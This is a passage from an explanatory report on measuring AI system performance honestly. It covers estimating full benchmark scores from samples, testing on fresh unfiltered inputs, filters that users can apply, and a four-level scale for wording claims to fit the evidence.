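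These methods learn from earlier models and are less accurate when new models differ from them. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, estimated full scores from 10% of the questions. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, the best method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the plain average of a random sample. When they fitted the method to models from the weaker half and tested it on the strongest 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found the same pattern across 19 benchmarks and concluded that prediction "fails just when it is most needed", on new models at the frontier.

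Zhang and colleagues did find one method that beat the random sample on stronger models too. It uses predictions only to adjust the result from a random sample. Suppose the company uses its early version's results to predict how the finished system would do on each excluded report. The predictions average 20% on the 100 sampled reports, of which the system fixed 15%, and 18% on the 500 untested ones. Since the predictions were 5 points too high on the sample, the company lowers the 18% to 13%. The estimate for all 600 excluded reports is then (100 × 15% + 500 × 13%) / 600, or 13.3%, and the pool estimate falls from 41% to 40%.

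*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor prediction model makes such an estimate less precise than it could be but doesn't bias it. The gain over a random sample can be small. On the strongest models in Bowyer and colleagues' test, this method had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample.

### Running the system on fresh inputs

The best evidence for a claim about real use is a fresh, unfiltered sample from that use. The company could take the first 200 fault reports that arrive after 1 March, run its finished system on every one, and have engineers judge the repairs. If the system fixes 88, the estimated success rate is 44%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

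The company should set the start date, the number of reports and the definition of a successful repair in advance, so that it can't stop when the results look good. It also has to keep the system unchanged during the test. If engineers improve the prompt after seeing the first 50 results, the results from the 200 reports no longer describe a single system, and the company needs a new sample for the improved one.

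This method covers changes that a sample of last year's exclusions would miss, such as a new version of the product with new kinds of faults. It also requires no assumptions about how the old filter worked, so it is the best option when nobody kept records. But engineers must grade 200 repairs by hand, including the awkward ones.

A sample of 200 is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the 200 repairs deletes a customer's data, the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as 1.5%. And customers may change what they send once they know an AI handles it, perhaps forwarding tedious faults they used to fix themselves, so the company should repeat the test from time to time.

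Some public programmes offer parts of this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests leading models on private datasets that outside experts can contribute. The items are new to the developers, but a contributor may have filtered them. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes another NIST programme, which includes field tests with human users in realistic scenarios. These tests are closer to an unfiltered sample, although the agency still chooses the scenarios.

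Field tests seem worth the trouble. In a response to draft NIST guidance, Princeton University researchers cite a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their results in deployment.

### Filters that users can apply themselves

If a customer can apply the company's filter before running the system, the relevant figure is the 80% success rate on kept reports, not the rate on every input. A clinic can reject a blurred image on the spot, and a support team can send back a report that has no error message. CAST's run-in was similarly useful because it selected patients the way doctors already did.

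The company should then give the retention rate along with the 80%. Of every 100 reports, 40 would pass the filter, and the system would fix 32 of those and fail on eight. The customer's engineers would still have to handle the other 60. The customer should also check that its staff apply the rule as the company did, for example by having them sort 100 recent reports and seeing whether about 40 pass. If 70 pass, they are probably letting through reports that the company would have excluded, and the 80% no longer applies.

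Nobody can apply a filter that depends on the right answer without knowing that answer. Users can't restrict a deployed system to the questions it will get right, because if they knew which those were, they would have little need to run it. Someone with a new chemistry question usually can't apply GPQA Diamond's two-expert rule either.

A system's confidence score can substitute, imperfectly, for the original selection of inputs, and a risk-coverage curve shows how well it does so. The advertised accuracy should then be the accuracy on new inputs that pass the confidence threshold.

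### Matching the wording to the evidence

The company could choose its wording from a scale with four levels. The examples below use its results from this section.

| Level of claim | Evidence needed | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one success that someone has checked | "The system can fix some software faults." |
| Rate on kept items | Results on the kept items and a description of the filter | "It fixed 80% of the 400 reports that passed our filter, out of 1,000." |
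| Rate on the pool | Results on a random sample of the exclusions, or selection with known chances | "We estimate that it would fix 41% of last year's 1,000 reports, give or take 4 points." |
| Rate in the target population | A fresh, unfiltered sample from the intended use | "It fixed 44% of 200 consecutive new reports, give or take 7 points." |

A reweighted score falls between the second and third levels, so the company should include the assumption in the claim itself: "It would fix about 70% of last year's reports if it did as well on the excluded reports as on kept reports of the same length." Readers who know that the filter removed vague reports can then see why the figure is probably too high.

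The same care applies to claims that one system is better than another. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. In that case, a company can say that its model did better on the test, but it doesn't have enough evidence to say that the model is better at similar questions in general.
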